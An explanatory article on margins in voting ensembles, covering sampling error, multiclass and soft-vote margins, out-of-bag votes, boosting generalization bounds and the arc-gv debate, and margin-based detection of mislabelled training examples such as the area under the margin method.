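The size of the error follows from the same identity as before. For a randomly drawn tree, y h(x) is +1 with probability (1 + m)/2 and −1 otherwise. Its mean is m. Its square is always 1, so its variance is 1 − m². The margin of the forest is the average of T such values, and if the draws are independent its standard deviation is

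√((1 − m²)/T).

With m = 0.2 and T = 100, the standard deviation of the measured margin is √(0.96/100), or about 0.1, so the true margin is only about two standard deviations from zero. The number of correct votes follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 60, which gives the forest about a 1.7% chance of a wrong majority and a 1% chance of a tie. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many trees. With 1,000 trees, it falls to about 0.03, and a wrong majority becomes extremely unlikely.

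Schapire and colleagues use a simpler upper limit in their proofs, the Chernoff bound, which applies to averages of independent draws. By this bound, the chance of a tie or a reversal is at most e^(−m²T/2). For m = 0.2 and T = 100, the bound is 0.135, five times the actual chance of about 0.027. The bound holds for every m and T and shows that the chance shrinks exponentially as trees are added.

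A forest's error rate can settle long before the individual margins do. On a simulated problem with three labels, Breiman found that bagged trees had an error of 21.8% with 10 voters, 19.4% with 25, and 19.3% with either 50 or 100. But with 25 voters and two labels, the measured margin of an example whose true margin is 0.2 still has a standard deviation of about 0.2. Extra voters mostly change the predictions for examples with margins near zero, and the error rate stays almost the same because some of these become correct while others become wrong. Ranking predictions by their margins may therefore take far more trees than making the predictions.

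The formula assumes that the training set is fixed and the voters are independent draws given that set. This is true of bagging and random forests, even if the trees tend to make the same mistakes, but not of AdaBoost, where each voter depends on the ones before it. Larsen and Schalburg, like Schapire and colleagues, apply the same calculation to boosted ensembles by drawing voters at random from the finished ensemble, with probabilities equal to their vote weights. The formula then describes how well a small random sample of voters reproduces the full vote. A small sampling error does not mean that the prediction is likely to be right in either case, since the vote can consistently favor the wrong label.

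### More than two labels

With several labels, Schapire and colleagues define the margin of an example as the weight for the correct label minus the largest weight for any single wrong label. Breiman uses the same definition for random forests. The margin still lies between −1 and +1, and a positive value still means the ensemble's prediction is correct. With two labels there is only one wrong label, so the definition reduces to the earlier one.

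The margin no longer determines the correct label's vote share, because the remaining votes can be divided in different ways. With three labels and a margin of 0.05, the correct label's share can range from 36.7%, if the two wrong labels are tied, to 52.5%, if one of them has no votes.

Nor does the leading label's share determine how close the vote was. The top-two gap, now taken between vote shares, can be quite different for two votes with the same leading share:

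| Vote shares (%) | Leading share | Top-two gap | Switches to the runner-up that reverse the result, out of 100 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 / 35 / 25 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3 |
| 40 / 15 / 15 / 15 / 15 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 13 |

The last column applies the half-the-margin rule to the gap. The rule assumes the most damaging change, in which voters leave the leader and all join the runner-up. Other changes have to involve more voters to overturn the result. In the first vote, if only supporters of the third label move to the runner-up, six must move to put it ahead, at 41 to 40. In the second, if voters leave the leader and spread evenly over the other four labels, 20 must leave to produce a tie.

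Unlike the margin, the gap does not depend on the true label. With two labels it is simply the size of the margin, but with three or more it may be smaller. The vote of 40/35/25 on labels A, B and C shows the difference:

| True label | Top-two gap | Voting margin | Correct votes minus all wrong votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | +0.05 | −0.20 |
| B | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.30 |
| C | 0.05 | −0.15 | −0.50 |

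If the leading label is correct, the margin equals the gap. If the runner-up is correct, the margin is minus the gap. If the true label is C, the margin is −0.15, even though the gap between the top two labels is the same. A very negative margin can therefore mean either that the ensemble was confident in a wrong label or that the true label received few votes.

The last column extends the two-class formula to several labels in another way, by subtracting all the wrong votes from the correct ones. This equals 2p − 1, where p is the correct label's share, so it is positive only if the correct label has an absolute majority. In the first row it is −0.20 even though the prediction is right, so a negative value does not imply an error. It is also −0.20 for the 40/15/15/15/15 vote if the leader is correct, so a close contest and a clear one can have the same value. A positive value guarantees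 a correct prediction, because the voting margin is never smaller than this variant.

Some methods let a voter support several labels instead of one. In one version of boosting for weak voters, for example, a voter that reads handwritten characters might name "6", "8" and "9" as plausible. Schapire and colleagues keep the same definition of the margin for such votes, but the labels' shares can sum to more than one. If three equally weighted voters name {6, 8}, {6, 9} and {8}, then "6" and "8" each have a share of two thirds and "9" has one third.

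Margins from these methods are on a different scale from ordinary voting margins. With error-correcting output codes, each round assigns every label to +1 or −1 and trains a voter to tell the two groups apart. The voter's answer counts as a vote for every label in the chosen group. If the assignments are random, a wrong label falls in the same group as the correct one about half the time. So even if every voter is right, each wrong label gets about half the possible votes, and the margin is only about 0.5. In the experiments of Schapire and colleagues, this method tended to give lower margins than boosting with the same kind of tree, and the way it counts votes would explain at least part of the difference.

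### Counting votes or averaging probabilities

Many voters can give a probability for each label as well as a single choice. A tree, for example, can use the proportions of the labels among the training examples in the leaf that the input reaches. The ensemble can then average these probabilities and predict the label with the highest average. This is called soft voting, and the method described so far is called hard voting. The random forests in the Python library scikit-learn use soft voting, unlike Breiman's original forests.

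The library's documentation illustrates soft voting with three equally weighted voters. The last row adds the result of counting their votes:

| | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Voter 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Voter 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Average probability | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Share of votes | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0 |

Label 2 wins by both voting and averaging, but its lead is 0.33 by votes and only 0.03 by average probability. The two methods can also pick different winners. If three spam filters give an email probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10 of being spam, the vote is two to one for spam, but the average is 0.373, which favors "not spam". If the email is spam, the voting margin is +0.33, while the margin from the averages is 2 × 0.373 − 1, or about −0.25.

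Such disagreements about the winner seem to matter little overall. Breiman computed both results for every classification data set in his bagging experiments, and the error rates were always virtually identical. But the two margins are not interchangeable, because they can differ tenfold even when the predictions agree, as in the example above.

Counting votes and averaging probabilities each lose some information. Suppose 100 voters all give the correct label a probability of 0.65. Counting gives a margin of 1 and averaging gives 0.3. If instead 65 voters are certain of the correct label and 35 are certain of the wrong one, both methods give 0.3. Averaging therefore cannot distinguish unsure voters who agree from certain voters who disagree. Counting separates these two cases, but it gives a margin of 1 whether all the voters give the correct label a probability of 0.65 or 0.99.

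Averaging the trees' probabilities gives a smaller sampling error than counting their votes. Each voter contributes a number between −1 and +1 instead of one of the two extremes, so the variance is at most 1 − m², and usually less. The advantage disappears if the trees grow until every leaf contains only one label, because all the probabilities are then 0 or 1 and averaging them is the same as counting votes.

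The randomForest package for the statistical language R also lets users change how the winner is picked, through a setting called the cutoff. According to R Documentation's *Classification and Regression with Random Forest*, the winner is the label with the highest ratio of vote share to cutoff. By default all cutoffs are equal, so the label with the most votes wins. If a user lowers the cutoff for spam to 0.3 and raises the other to 0.7, an email with 40% of the votes for spam has ratios of 1.33 and 0.86, so the forest labels it spam. If the email is spam, that prediction is correct, but the voting margin is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, because the package's margin code, in Debian's *margin.R*, subtracts the largest other vote share from the true label's share and ignores the cutoffs. With unequal cutoffs, the sign of the margin therefore no longer shows whether the prediction was right.

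### Votes from trees that did not train on the example

A training example's margin depends heavily on which trees vote. A fully grown tree normally classifies all its own training examples correctly, because it keeps splitting until each leaf contains a single label. In a random forest, about 63% of the trees have trained on any given example, and these normally vote for its recorded label. Only the other 37% or so show how the forest would classify the example if it were new. Breiman calls their votes "out-of-bag" because the example was not in those trees' training samples.

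With two labels, if m is the margin among the out-of-bag trees, the margin among all trees (the in-sample margin) is about

0.63 + 0.37 m.

If the out-of-bag trees vote 70 to 30 against the recorded label, m = −0.4, but the in-sample margin is still about +0.48. Even if every out-of-bag tree votes against the label, the in-sample margin is about +0.26. In-sample votes from a forest of fully grown trees can therefore make every training example look correctly classified, including those that the forest would get wrong if they were new. The out-of-bag margin avoids this effect of memorisation.

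The R package stores out-of-bag votes and computes its margins from them. R Documentation's *predict method for random forest objects* states that the function returns out-of-bag predictions if the user supplies no new data. If the user passes in the training examples as new data, every tree votes on each example, including the trees that trained on it, so the votes are in-sample. scikit-learn computes out-of-bag estimates only if the user turns them on.

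Out-of-bag margins are noisier because fewer trees vote. In a forest of 100 trees, an example has about 37 out-of-bag votes, which raises the standard deviation at m = 0.2 from 0.10 to 0.16. With the R package's default of 500 trees, about 184 trees vote and the standard deviation is 0.07. In a very small forest, some examples have no out-of-bag votes. With ten trees, the chance that all of them trained on a particular example is 0.63¹⁰, or about 1%. The number of out-of-bag votes varies between examples, and the R package records it for each one, so users can check how many votes were used to calculate a margin.

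Breiman notes that out-of-bag error rates tend to be slightly too high because a vote among a third of the trees is a little less accurate than a vote among all of them. The bias shrinks as the forest grows. He also cites his earlier evidence that the out-of-bag estimate is as accurate as one from a separate test set as large as the training set.

Standard AdaBoost trains every voter on the whole training set, changing only the examples' weights from one voter to the next, so all its margins on training examples are in-sample. To see how a boosted ensemble votes on examples it has not trained on, one has to set some aside.

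## What margins on training examples say about new examples

An experiment by Schapire and colleagues suggests that margins on training examples are informative about new examples. They used AdaBoost to combine decision trees built by C4.5, a standard tree-building algorithm, on a letter-recognition task with 26 labels. A single tree had a test error of 13.8%, and bagging 1,000 trees lowered it to 6.6%. With five trees, AdaBoost classified every training example correctly and had a test error of 8.4%. As more trees were added, the test error fell to 3.1% by round 1,000.

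The final ensemble had more than two million tree nodes. One would normally expect a classifier that complex to overfit, that is, to fit peculiarities of the training examples that do not recur in new ones. An early bound by Freund and Schapire also gave reason to expect overfitting, because its allowance for overfitting grows with the square root of the number of rounds and is about 14 times as large at round 1,000 as at round 5.

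Schapire and colleagues found that the two ensembles differed in their margin distributions. A margin distribution gives, for each θ from −1 to +1, the fraction of a set of examples whose margin is at most θ. Its value at θ = 0 on the training set is the training error, which was zero from round 5 onwards. But about 7.7% of the training examples had margins below 0.5 at round 5, and none did by round 100.

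AdaBoost achieved this partly by reducing the largest margins. After 1,000 rounds of bagging, as many as half of the training examples had a margin of 1, meaning a unanimous vote for the correct label. With AdaBoost, even the largest margin stayed well below 1, but far fewer examples had margins close to zero.

### Why AdaBoost raises the small margins

With two labels, a short calculation shows why the small margins grow. Let F(x) be the ensemble's raw score and A the sum of its raw vote weights, so that the voting margin is y F(x)/A. If an example's voting margin is at most θ, then y F(x) is at most θA, and e^(θA − y F(x)) is at least 1. The fraction of such examples is therefore at most the average of e^(θA − y F(x)) over the training set.

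That average is the exponential loss multiplied by e^(θA), and AdaBoost's rule for reweighting examples makes it easy to compute. Each round, with weighted error ε, multiplies the exponential loss by 2√(ε(1 − ε)). Including the factor for θ, the fraction of training examples with a margin of at most θ is at most the product, over all rounds, of

2 √(ε^(1−θ) (1 − ε)^(1+θ)).

Suppose every voter has a weighted error ε of 0.3 and θ = 0.1. Each round then multiplies the bound by about 0.956. After 100 rounds, at most 1.1% of the training examples can have a margin of 0.1 or less. After 206 rounds the bound is below one in 10,000, so a training set of 10,000 can contain no such examples. In practice ε tends to rise towards one half as the reweighted examples get harder, so the bound shrinks more slowly. Schapire and colleagues left open when this slowdown is mild enough for the bound to stay useful.

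### The theorem

Large training margins also come with a guarantee about new examples. Let H be the set of all voters that the base algorithm could produce, such as all trees of a given size over yes-or-no features, and let |H| be their number. Draw n training examples independently from some distribution, and write f(x) for an ensemble's score after division by the total vote weight. Schapire and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every weighted vote over H satisfies, for every θ > 0,

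P_new[y f(x) ≤ 0] ≤ P_train[y f(x) ≤ θ] + C √( ln n · ln|H| / (θ² n) + ln(1/δ) / n ),

where C is a fixed constant. On the left is the chance of an error (or a tie) on a new example from the same distribution. The first term on the right is the margin distribution at θ, and the rest is an allowance for overfitting. A higher θ makes the allowance smaller but counts more training examples against the ensemble, and one may pick whichever θ gives the lowest total.

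The number of voters in the ensemble does not appear in the bound. The allowance is the same for 1,000 trees as for five, so the larger ensemble has a lower bound if its margins are larger. The theorem applies regardless of how the ensemble was built, so it covers bagging as well as boosting.

Trees that split on continuous features form an infinite set, so ln|H| is infinite and the bound is useless. A second version of the theorem replaces ln|H| with the set's VC dimension d times a logarithmic factor. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the voters can label in every possible way, and it measures how flexible a single voter is.

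### Replacing a large vote by a small one

The number of voters drops out because an ensemble with large margins behaves much like a small random sample of its own voters. Draw k voters at random according to their vote weights, as in the previous section, and let g be their unweighted vote. By the Chernoff bound, the chance that g's score exceeds f(x) by θ/2 or more is at most e^(−kθ²/8), and the same limit applies to a shortfall of that size. The proof uses this twice, with a comparison between training and new examples in between:

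1. If f is wrong on a new example, its margin there is at most 0, so g's margin is very probably at most θ/2. The error rate of f is therefore at most the fraction of new examples on which g has a margin of θ/2 or less, plus e^(−kθ²/8).
2. There are at most |H|^k possible samples g. Because this list is finite and exists before anyone sees the data, the fraction of margins at or below θ/2 is nearly the same on training examples as on new ones, for all the g's at once. The discrepancy is roughly √(k ln|H| / (2n)) at most.
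3. If f has a margin above θ on a training example, g's margin there is very probably above θ/2. So the fraction for g on the training set is at most the fraction of examples where f has a margin of θ or less, plus another e^(−kθ²/8).

For θ = 0.5 and a sample of k = 200 voters, e^(−kθ²/8) is about 0.002, whether the full ensemble has a thousand voters or a million. For θ = 0.1, the same accuracy requires 5,000 voters, because k has to grow as 1/θ². A vote with small margins is harder to replace with a simple rule, so its allowance is larger.

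With a million possible voters, a million training examples and all training margins above 0.5, the three steps bound the error rate at about 4.1%. With 10,000 training examples, the bound rises to about 34%, even with the best choice of k. Real trees come from a set far larger than a million, so their bounds are weaker. Schapire and colleagues call their bounds "very loose" and offer them as a qualitative explanation of the learning curves, not as a way to predict test error.

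### Sharper bounds, and what "tight" means

Later work reduced the allowance. Breiman's *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms* (1999) removed the square root for the case in which every training margin exceeds θ. This makes a large difference when the allowance is well below 1, because the square root of a small number is much larger than the number itself. Gao and Zhou's *On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) combined the two results into a single bound that also holds when some fraction p of the training examples has a margin of θ or less. Larsen and Schalburg improved this bound for finite sets of voters in 2025.

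The table omits constants and the terms for δ, and q stands for ln n · ln|H| / (θ² n). The last column assumes a million examples, a million possible voters, θ = 0.5 and p = 1%, except for Breiman's bound, which requires p = 0.

| Bound | Allowance on top of p | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Schapire and colleagues | √q | 2.8 points |
| Breiman (p = 0 only) | q | 0.08 points |
| Gao and Zhou | √(p q) + q | 0.35 points |
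| Larsen and Schalburg | √(p · ln(e/p) · ln\|H\| / (θ² n)) + ln(θ² n / ln\|H\|) · ln\|H\| / (θ² n) | 0.23 points |

The constants differ between rows, so the figures show how the formulas scale and are not error guarantees. The 2025 improvement is modest and comes from two quantities that the 1998 proof omits. A random sample of voters can misrepresent the full vote in either direction, and the 1998 proof includes only the discrepancies that hurt. Larsen and Schalburg also include the ones that help. Because sampling has similar effects on training and new examples, much of what sampling adds to the bound then cancels.

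Their bound is tight: it matches a known lower bound up to a constant factor. For almost any combination of θ, p, n and |H|, there is some data distribution and some set of voters for which, with constant probability, a vote with those training margins has an error rate that high. No general bound that uses only these quantities can be better by more than a constant factor. The error rate on a particular data set can still be far below a tight bound, because real data need not resemble the worst case. *Margin-Based Generalization Lower Bounds for Boosted Classifiers* (2019) gives a practical reason to find out whether a bound is tight. An algorithm designed to minimise a bound that is not tight may be minimising the wrong thing.

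For infinite sets of voters the gap closed more slowly. Høgsgaard and Larsen (2025), in *Improved Margin Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers*, came close to the lower bound, and Høgsgaard (2026), in *Tight Generalization Bound for AdaBoost*, reached it for the case in which all training margins exceed some γ, using a proof idea that arose in exchanges with ChatGPT 5.5. If every voter's weighted error is at most ½ − γ, AdaBoost pushes all training margins above γ/2 within ln(n)/γ² rounds. Its error rate on new examples is then at most of the order of

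d ln(nγ²/d) / (nγ²) + ln(1/δ)/n,

and for some data sources it is that high. AdaBoost is not the best possible method by this standard. Høgsgaard and Larsen prove that a majority vote of three AdaBoost ensembles, each trained on its own sample, removes the factor ln(nγ²/d) from the expected error.

### The dispute over the smallest margin

If performance on new examples depends on large margins, an algorithm that makes the margins larger should do better. Breiman designed such an algorithm, arc-gv, which differs from AdaBoost only in the weight it gives each voter. Arc-gv subtracts ½ ln((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)) from AdaBoost's weight, where ρ is the smallest training margin so far. Under suitable conditions, the smallest margin then converges to the largest value that any weighting of the voters can achieve, which AdaBoost does not guarantee.

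Breiman ran AdaBoost and arc-gv with decision trees of a fixed number of leaves. Arc-gv produced higher margins throughout the distribution, yet it did worse on test data in almost every case. He concluded that the margin-based explanation "is not complete". His own bound, which depends on the smallest margin and is sharper than the 1998 theorem, made the result harder to explain.

In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiment with 16-leaf trees and 500 rounds, confirmed the main finding, and then examined the trees. Each cell in the table gives AdaBoost's figure followed by arc-gv's, both averaged over ten random splits of the data.

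| Data set | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere (radar) | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice (DNA) | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Arc-gv's trees were deeper on every data set. Allowing deeper trees greatly increases the number of possible 16-leaf trees, so arc-gv was in effect choosing from a larger H. Its individual trees also had a wider gap between training and test error. These results are consistent with the theorem, because a larger ln|H| can cancel the benefit of larger margins.

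I would expect this to explain some of the difference, but the evidence is uneven.

On the digits 1 and 7, AdaBoost's and arc-gv's trees were almost equally deep. The average gap between a tree's training and test error was 1.9 percentage points for AdaBoost and 2.0 for arc-gv, but arc-gv still made nearly twice as many errors.

Reyzin and Schapire switched to decision stumps to hold complexity fixed. Arc-gv's margins were then no longer higher overall. After 100 rounds, its smallest margin was higher than AdaBoost's on three of the five data sets, but its average margin was much lower on all five, for example 0.07 against AdaBoost's 0.27 on breast cancer. AdaBoost had lower test error on four of the five, mostly by small amounts, such as 6.28% against 6.38% on the digits 4 and 9 and 6.79% against 7.22% on splice. Arc-gv had slightly lower test error on breast cancer, despite its lower average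 margin.

These results fit the 1998 theorem, which depends on the whole margin distribution. A single outlier or mislabeled example can keep the smallest margin low, however well the ensemble does on the rest. An algorithm that focuses on increasing the smallest margin may end up with smaller margins on thousands of other examples.

Experiments by Grove and Schuurmans, which Schapire and colleagues discuss, support this reading. They took ensembles that AdaBoost had already built and used linear programming to choose vote weights that made the smallest margin as large as possible. More often than not, the test error rose. Only the weights on the trees changed, so deeper trees cannot be the reason. But on the ionosphere data, Breiman found that every margin rose and the test error rose too. Schapire and colleagues reply that the dataset's 351 examples are far too few for their bounds to apply.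 This is true, but it also means that their theory cannot explain the result.

The decisive experiment would compare two ensembles with equally complex voters, one of which has higher margins throughout. Reyzin and Schapire looked for such a case with arc-gv and AdaBoost and did not find one. AdaBoost had the higher average margins with every type of fixed-complexity voter they tried.

### Good predictions with small margins

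Gradient boosting, like AdaBoost, adds trees one at a time, but its trees output real numbers instead of votes of +1 or −1. In *Margins are Insufficient for Explaining Gradient Boosting*, Grønlund, Kamma and Larsen (2020) compared AdaBoost with LightGBM, a widely used gradient booster, giving both the same number of leaves per tree. To make the margins comparable, they rescaled each LightGBM tree so that its largest absolute output was 1.

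| Data set | Test error, AdaBoost | Test error, LightGBM | Mean margin, AdaBoost | Mean margin, LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Cover | 3.3% | 2.9% | 0.170 | 0.028 |
| Boone | 5.9% | 5.5% | 0.311 | 0.082 |
| Higgs | 27.7% | 25.1% | 0.075 | 0.018 |
| Diabetes | 26.8% | 26.0% | 0.148 | 0.142 |

LightGBM had smaller margins and a lower test error than AdaBoost on all four. Reyzin and Schapire's reply does not explain this result, because LightGBM's trees were at least as deep as AdaBoost's.

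Grønlund and colleagues attribute the small margins to the way LightGBM's trees vote. On Forest Cover, most tree outputs were close to zero, and only about one in 5,000 was above 0.95 in absolute value. Suppose 100 trees have equal weights, and the first outputs +1 on an example with label +1 while the other 99 output 0. No tree has voted against the label, but the margin falls from 1 to 0.01 because the later trees add nothing to the score and their weights still count in the divisor.

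Grønlund and colleagues prove a bound that also accounts for how far the individual voters' outputs lie from the ensemble's score. If most voters output values near zero, the outputs vary little, and a small random sample of voters can reproduce the full vote even when the margin is small. In the most favourable case, the allowance depends on 1/θ instead of 1/θ². The quantities in the new bound were better for LightGBM on all four data sets, as were the test errors, though Grønlund and colleagues note that this does not prove they have found the real explanation.

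This is consistent with the lower bounds, whose worst cases use voters that always output +1 or −1. A bound can be tight for voters in general and still be loose for trees that mostly abstain.

### Voters that each single out one point

Averaging many votes does not always smooth out the voters' individual mistakes, so ensembles still need a theory of margins. Schapire and colleagues give an example in which voting makes predictions worse. Each voter gives one label at a single point of the input space and the opposite label everywhere else, except for two constant voters, one that always predicts +1 and one that always predicts −1.

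Take any training set of n different inputs, whatever their labels. For each example, include the voter that gives the correct label at that point and the opposite label elsewhere. Then add one constant +1 voter for each positive example and one constant −1 voter for each negative example, which makes 2n voters in all. With three positive and two negative examples, the votes add up as follows:

| Voters | At a positive training example | At a negative training example | At a new input |
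|---|---|---|---|
| 3 that single out a positive example | +1 − 2 = −1 | −3 | −3 |
| 2 that single out a negative example | +2 | −1 + 1 = 0 | +2 |
| 3 constant +1 voters | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| 2 constant −1 voters | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | +2 | −2 | 0 |

The ensemble gets every training example right and is tied on every other input. It has only memorised the labels, even though each voter is about as simple as a classifier can be. By the AdaBoost calculation above, with θ = 0, boosting such voters would slowly produce a combination like this.

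The problem shows in the margins but not in the training error, which is zero. Every training margin is 2/(2n), or 1/n. If θ is below 1/n, the 1/θ² in the theorem makes the allowance larger than 1. If θ is 1/n or more, every training example counts against the ensemble. In both cases the bound exceeds 100%, so it doesn't limit the error on new examples.

Large training margins do not ensure accuracy on new examples if the individual voters can memorise the training set. A single voter that stores the training set as a lookup table gives every training example a margin of 1. A set of voters that can fit any labelling of n training examples has at least 2^n members, so ln|H| is at least 0.69n, and the allowance again exceeds 1 for any training set of realistic size. The same caution applies to the training margins of a forest of fully grown trees.

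### From an error rate to a single prediction

Even a bound low enough to be useful applies to a population. Suppose the theorem guarantees, with δ = 0.01, that a spam filter's error rate is at most 5%. The 99% confidence refers to the draw of the training set: at most one training set in a hundred would produce a filter whose error rate exceeds its bound. It is not the chance that the filter is right about a given email. The guarantee also assumes that new emails come from the same distribution as the training emails, so it no longer applies if spammers change their methods.

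The 5% is an average over all new emails, and the errors can be concentrated in a small part of them. In a group that makes up a share s of all emails, the error rate can be as high as 5% divided by s:

| Share of all emails in the group | Highest error rate the guarantee permits |
|---|---|
| 80% | 6.25% |
| 20% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 5% or less | 100% |

The theorem therefore limits the errors in large groups but not in small ones, and it guarantees nothing about a single email. The bound uses only the margins of the training examples, not the vote on the new email. If 95% of the vote weight is for "spam", the theorem does not imply that the email is more likely to be spam than one with 55%, or that the probability is 95%. With boosting in particular, the vote share can be a poor estimate of the probability. Estimating how often predictions with a 95% vote are right requires labeled examples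 that the voters have not trained on.

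## Negative margins and wrongly labelled examples

Labels can be wrong even on examples that the classifier has not trained on. A negative margin shows only that the classifier's prediction differs from the recorded label, and either may be wrong. People who clean data sets look for labelling errors by sorting the examples by margin and checking those with the lowest margins by hand.

The share of negative margins caused by wrong labels depends on the error rates of both the labels and the classifier. Suppose 5% of the labels in a two-class data set are wrong, and the classifier picks the wrong class for 10% of inputs, independently of the labelling errors. The margin is negative when either the label or the prediction is wrong, but not both. Only the label is wrong in 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5% of cases, and only the prediction is wrong in 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%, so about a third of the negative margins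 come from wrong labels. If the classifier errs on only 2% of inputs, the share rises to 72%.

A collection of images that classifiers get wrong will therefore accumulate labelling errors. ImageNet-Hard is such a collection, and *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports that human annotators judged 41% of its audited labels wrong.

In practice, a classifier's errors and the errors in the labels are often not independent. RVL-CDIP is a standard set of 400,000 scanned documents in 16 categories. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all the documents and found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, yet the best published classifier disagrees with only 1.2% of the test labels. If the test labels are wrong at the same rate, at least 9.3% of the test documents have a wrong label that this classifier predicts with a positive margin. In the "letter" category, 31.3% of the labels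 were wrong, and a classifier can learn a mistake this frequent as it would any other pattern.

### Area under the margin

Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking*, look at margins during training instead of at the end. Take a photo of a bird with the label "dog". Gradient steps on the photo itself raise its "dog" score, but steps on other bird photos raise its "bird" score, because a step on one example lowers the margin of a similar example with a different label. A correctly labelled bird gets support from both. The method has five steps:

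1. Pick a random share 1/(c + 1) of the training examples, where c is the number of labels, and give them a made-up label c + 1. With ten labels, this is one example in eleven.
2. Train the network, and at every epoch (one pass through the data) subtract each example's highest other score from the score of its recorded label. Stop before the first planned cut in the step size, when networks typically start to memorise difficult examples.
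3. Average each example's margins over the epochs. This average is the area under the margin, or AUM.
4. Find the 99th percentile of the AUM among the examples with the made-up label, and flag every other example at or below it.
5. Repeat with a different set of made-up labels, to test the examples that served as the threshold the first time.

The network can raise the score of the made-up label only by memorising the examples that carry it, so these examples behave much like falsely labelled ones. A threshold of zero would be too high for some data. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, up to 40% of the correctly labelled images had a negative AUM when 40% of all the images had false labels. Averaging the margin over training also matters, because the margins of a correctly and a falsely labelled image can cross several times.

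In the 2020 tests with many random false labels, at least 90% of the flagged labels were false (the precision), and the method flagged at least 90% of the false labels (the recall). With false labels on 40% of CIFAR-10, removing the flagged images cut a network's test error from 43.3% to 12.5%. Removing exactly the falsely labelled images cut it to 9.7%. On the original CIFAR-100, the method flagged 13% of the images, and removing them cut the error from 33.0% to 31.8%. On ImageNet, it flagged 2.7%, and removing them made no real difference.

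The method did badly when 40% of each class's labels were changed to one other class. On CIFAR-10 the error was 41.3% after cleaning, while the best competing method reached 16.0%. If 40% of birds have the label "dog", the network learns to give every bird about a 40% chance of being a dog. It gives the threshold examples' made-up label a chance of only about 1/(c + 1), where c is the number of classes, or 9% on CIFAR-10. The false "dog" labels therefore have higher margins than the threshold examples, and the method doesn't detect them.

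### How margins compare with other detectors

*Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) ranked examples by many scores. Each method flagged exactly as many examples as there were false labels, so the made-up class was not used. The table gives the percentage of false labels that each margin-based score missed. Because the numbers of flagged examples and false labels are equal, this is also the percentage of flagged labels that were correct.

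| Data | False labels | AUM | Margin of averaged probabilities | Margin at the last epoch | Held-out margin at the last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random false labels | 20% | 7.1 | 7.2 | 9.4 | 10.9 |
| CIFAR-100, each class confused with one other | 20% | 22.2 | 17.7 | 29.6 | 47.3 |
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three annotators | 9% | 23.9 | 23.4 | 33.4 | 29.9 |
| CIFAR-10N, worst of three annotators | 40% | 13.1 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 15.7 |
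| Clothing1M, labels from the web | 38% | 29.1 | 28.4 | 30.5 | 30.5 |
| Food-101N, labels from the web | 19% | 37.7 | 35.1 | 46.2 | 47.2 |

The most reliable score averaged each label's probability over the epochs and then took the margin between the logarithms of the averages. AUM was close behind in most tests. Real labelling errors were harder to find than random ones at similar error rates. On Food-101N, more than a third of the labels that AUM flagged as wrong were correct.

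Confident learning, a widely used alternative, trains several classifiers, each on part of the data, and uses each one to predict the labels of the examples it has not seen. For each label, it averages the predicted probability of that label over the examples that carry it. It then finds the labels whose probability for a given example exceeds their average, and flags the example if the most probable of these differs from the label it carries. On the CIFAR-10N majority labels, one version of confident learning missed 42% of the false labels at its own cut-off, while the averaged-probability margin missed 31% when it flagged the same number of examples. On a set of chest X-rays, *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) found that confident learning detected only 42.3% of the false labels, because its cut-offs favour precision over recall.

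Newer detectors have overtaken AUM in some tests. Li, Zheng and colleagues' method (*On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, 2026) adds up the uncertainty of a network's predictions over training, counting it as positive when the prediction agrees with the label and negative when it does not. They compared methods by F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. One test used chest X-rays with labels taken from written reports, which they checked against the majority view of five radiologists. Their method scored 83.6% and AUM scored 80.3%, the highest of the ten older methods. On a human-labelled version of CIFAR-100, AUM scored 74.5%, behind their method and three older methods that use large pretrained models.

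### After the network has memorised the labels

How well negative margins identify wrong labels depends on how long the network has trained. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a pretrained image network on the worst CIFAR-10N labels, 39.4% of which were false in their sample. After two epochs, 39.5% of the training examples had a negative margin. After 40 epochs, only 0.6% did, because the network had learned to predict 99% of the false labels. The size of the margins still carried some information. The loss, which closely follows the margin, was higher for a random false label than for a random correct one 76% of the time, compared with 98% after two epochs.

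A margin measured early in training avoids most of this memorisation, and a held-out margin avoids it because the classifier never trained on the example's label. A random forest's out-of-bag votes also avoid it, without extra training. But held-out margins did no better than ordinary ones in most of the tests by Pickler and colleagues, who had stopped training when accuracy on separate examples peaked. They suggest this is because each classifier trains on less data and because scores from different classifiers may not be on the same scale.

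Held-out margins helped on three tabular data sets where the networks had memorised many false labels. On one of these, a data set of human movements, the last-epoch margin missed 31.8% of the false labels and its held-out version missed 25.7%. AUM missed only 7.7%, because it averages the margin over all epochs, including the early ones.

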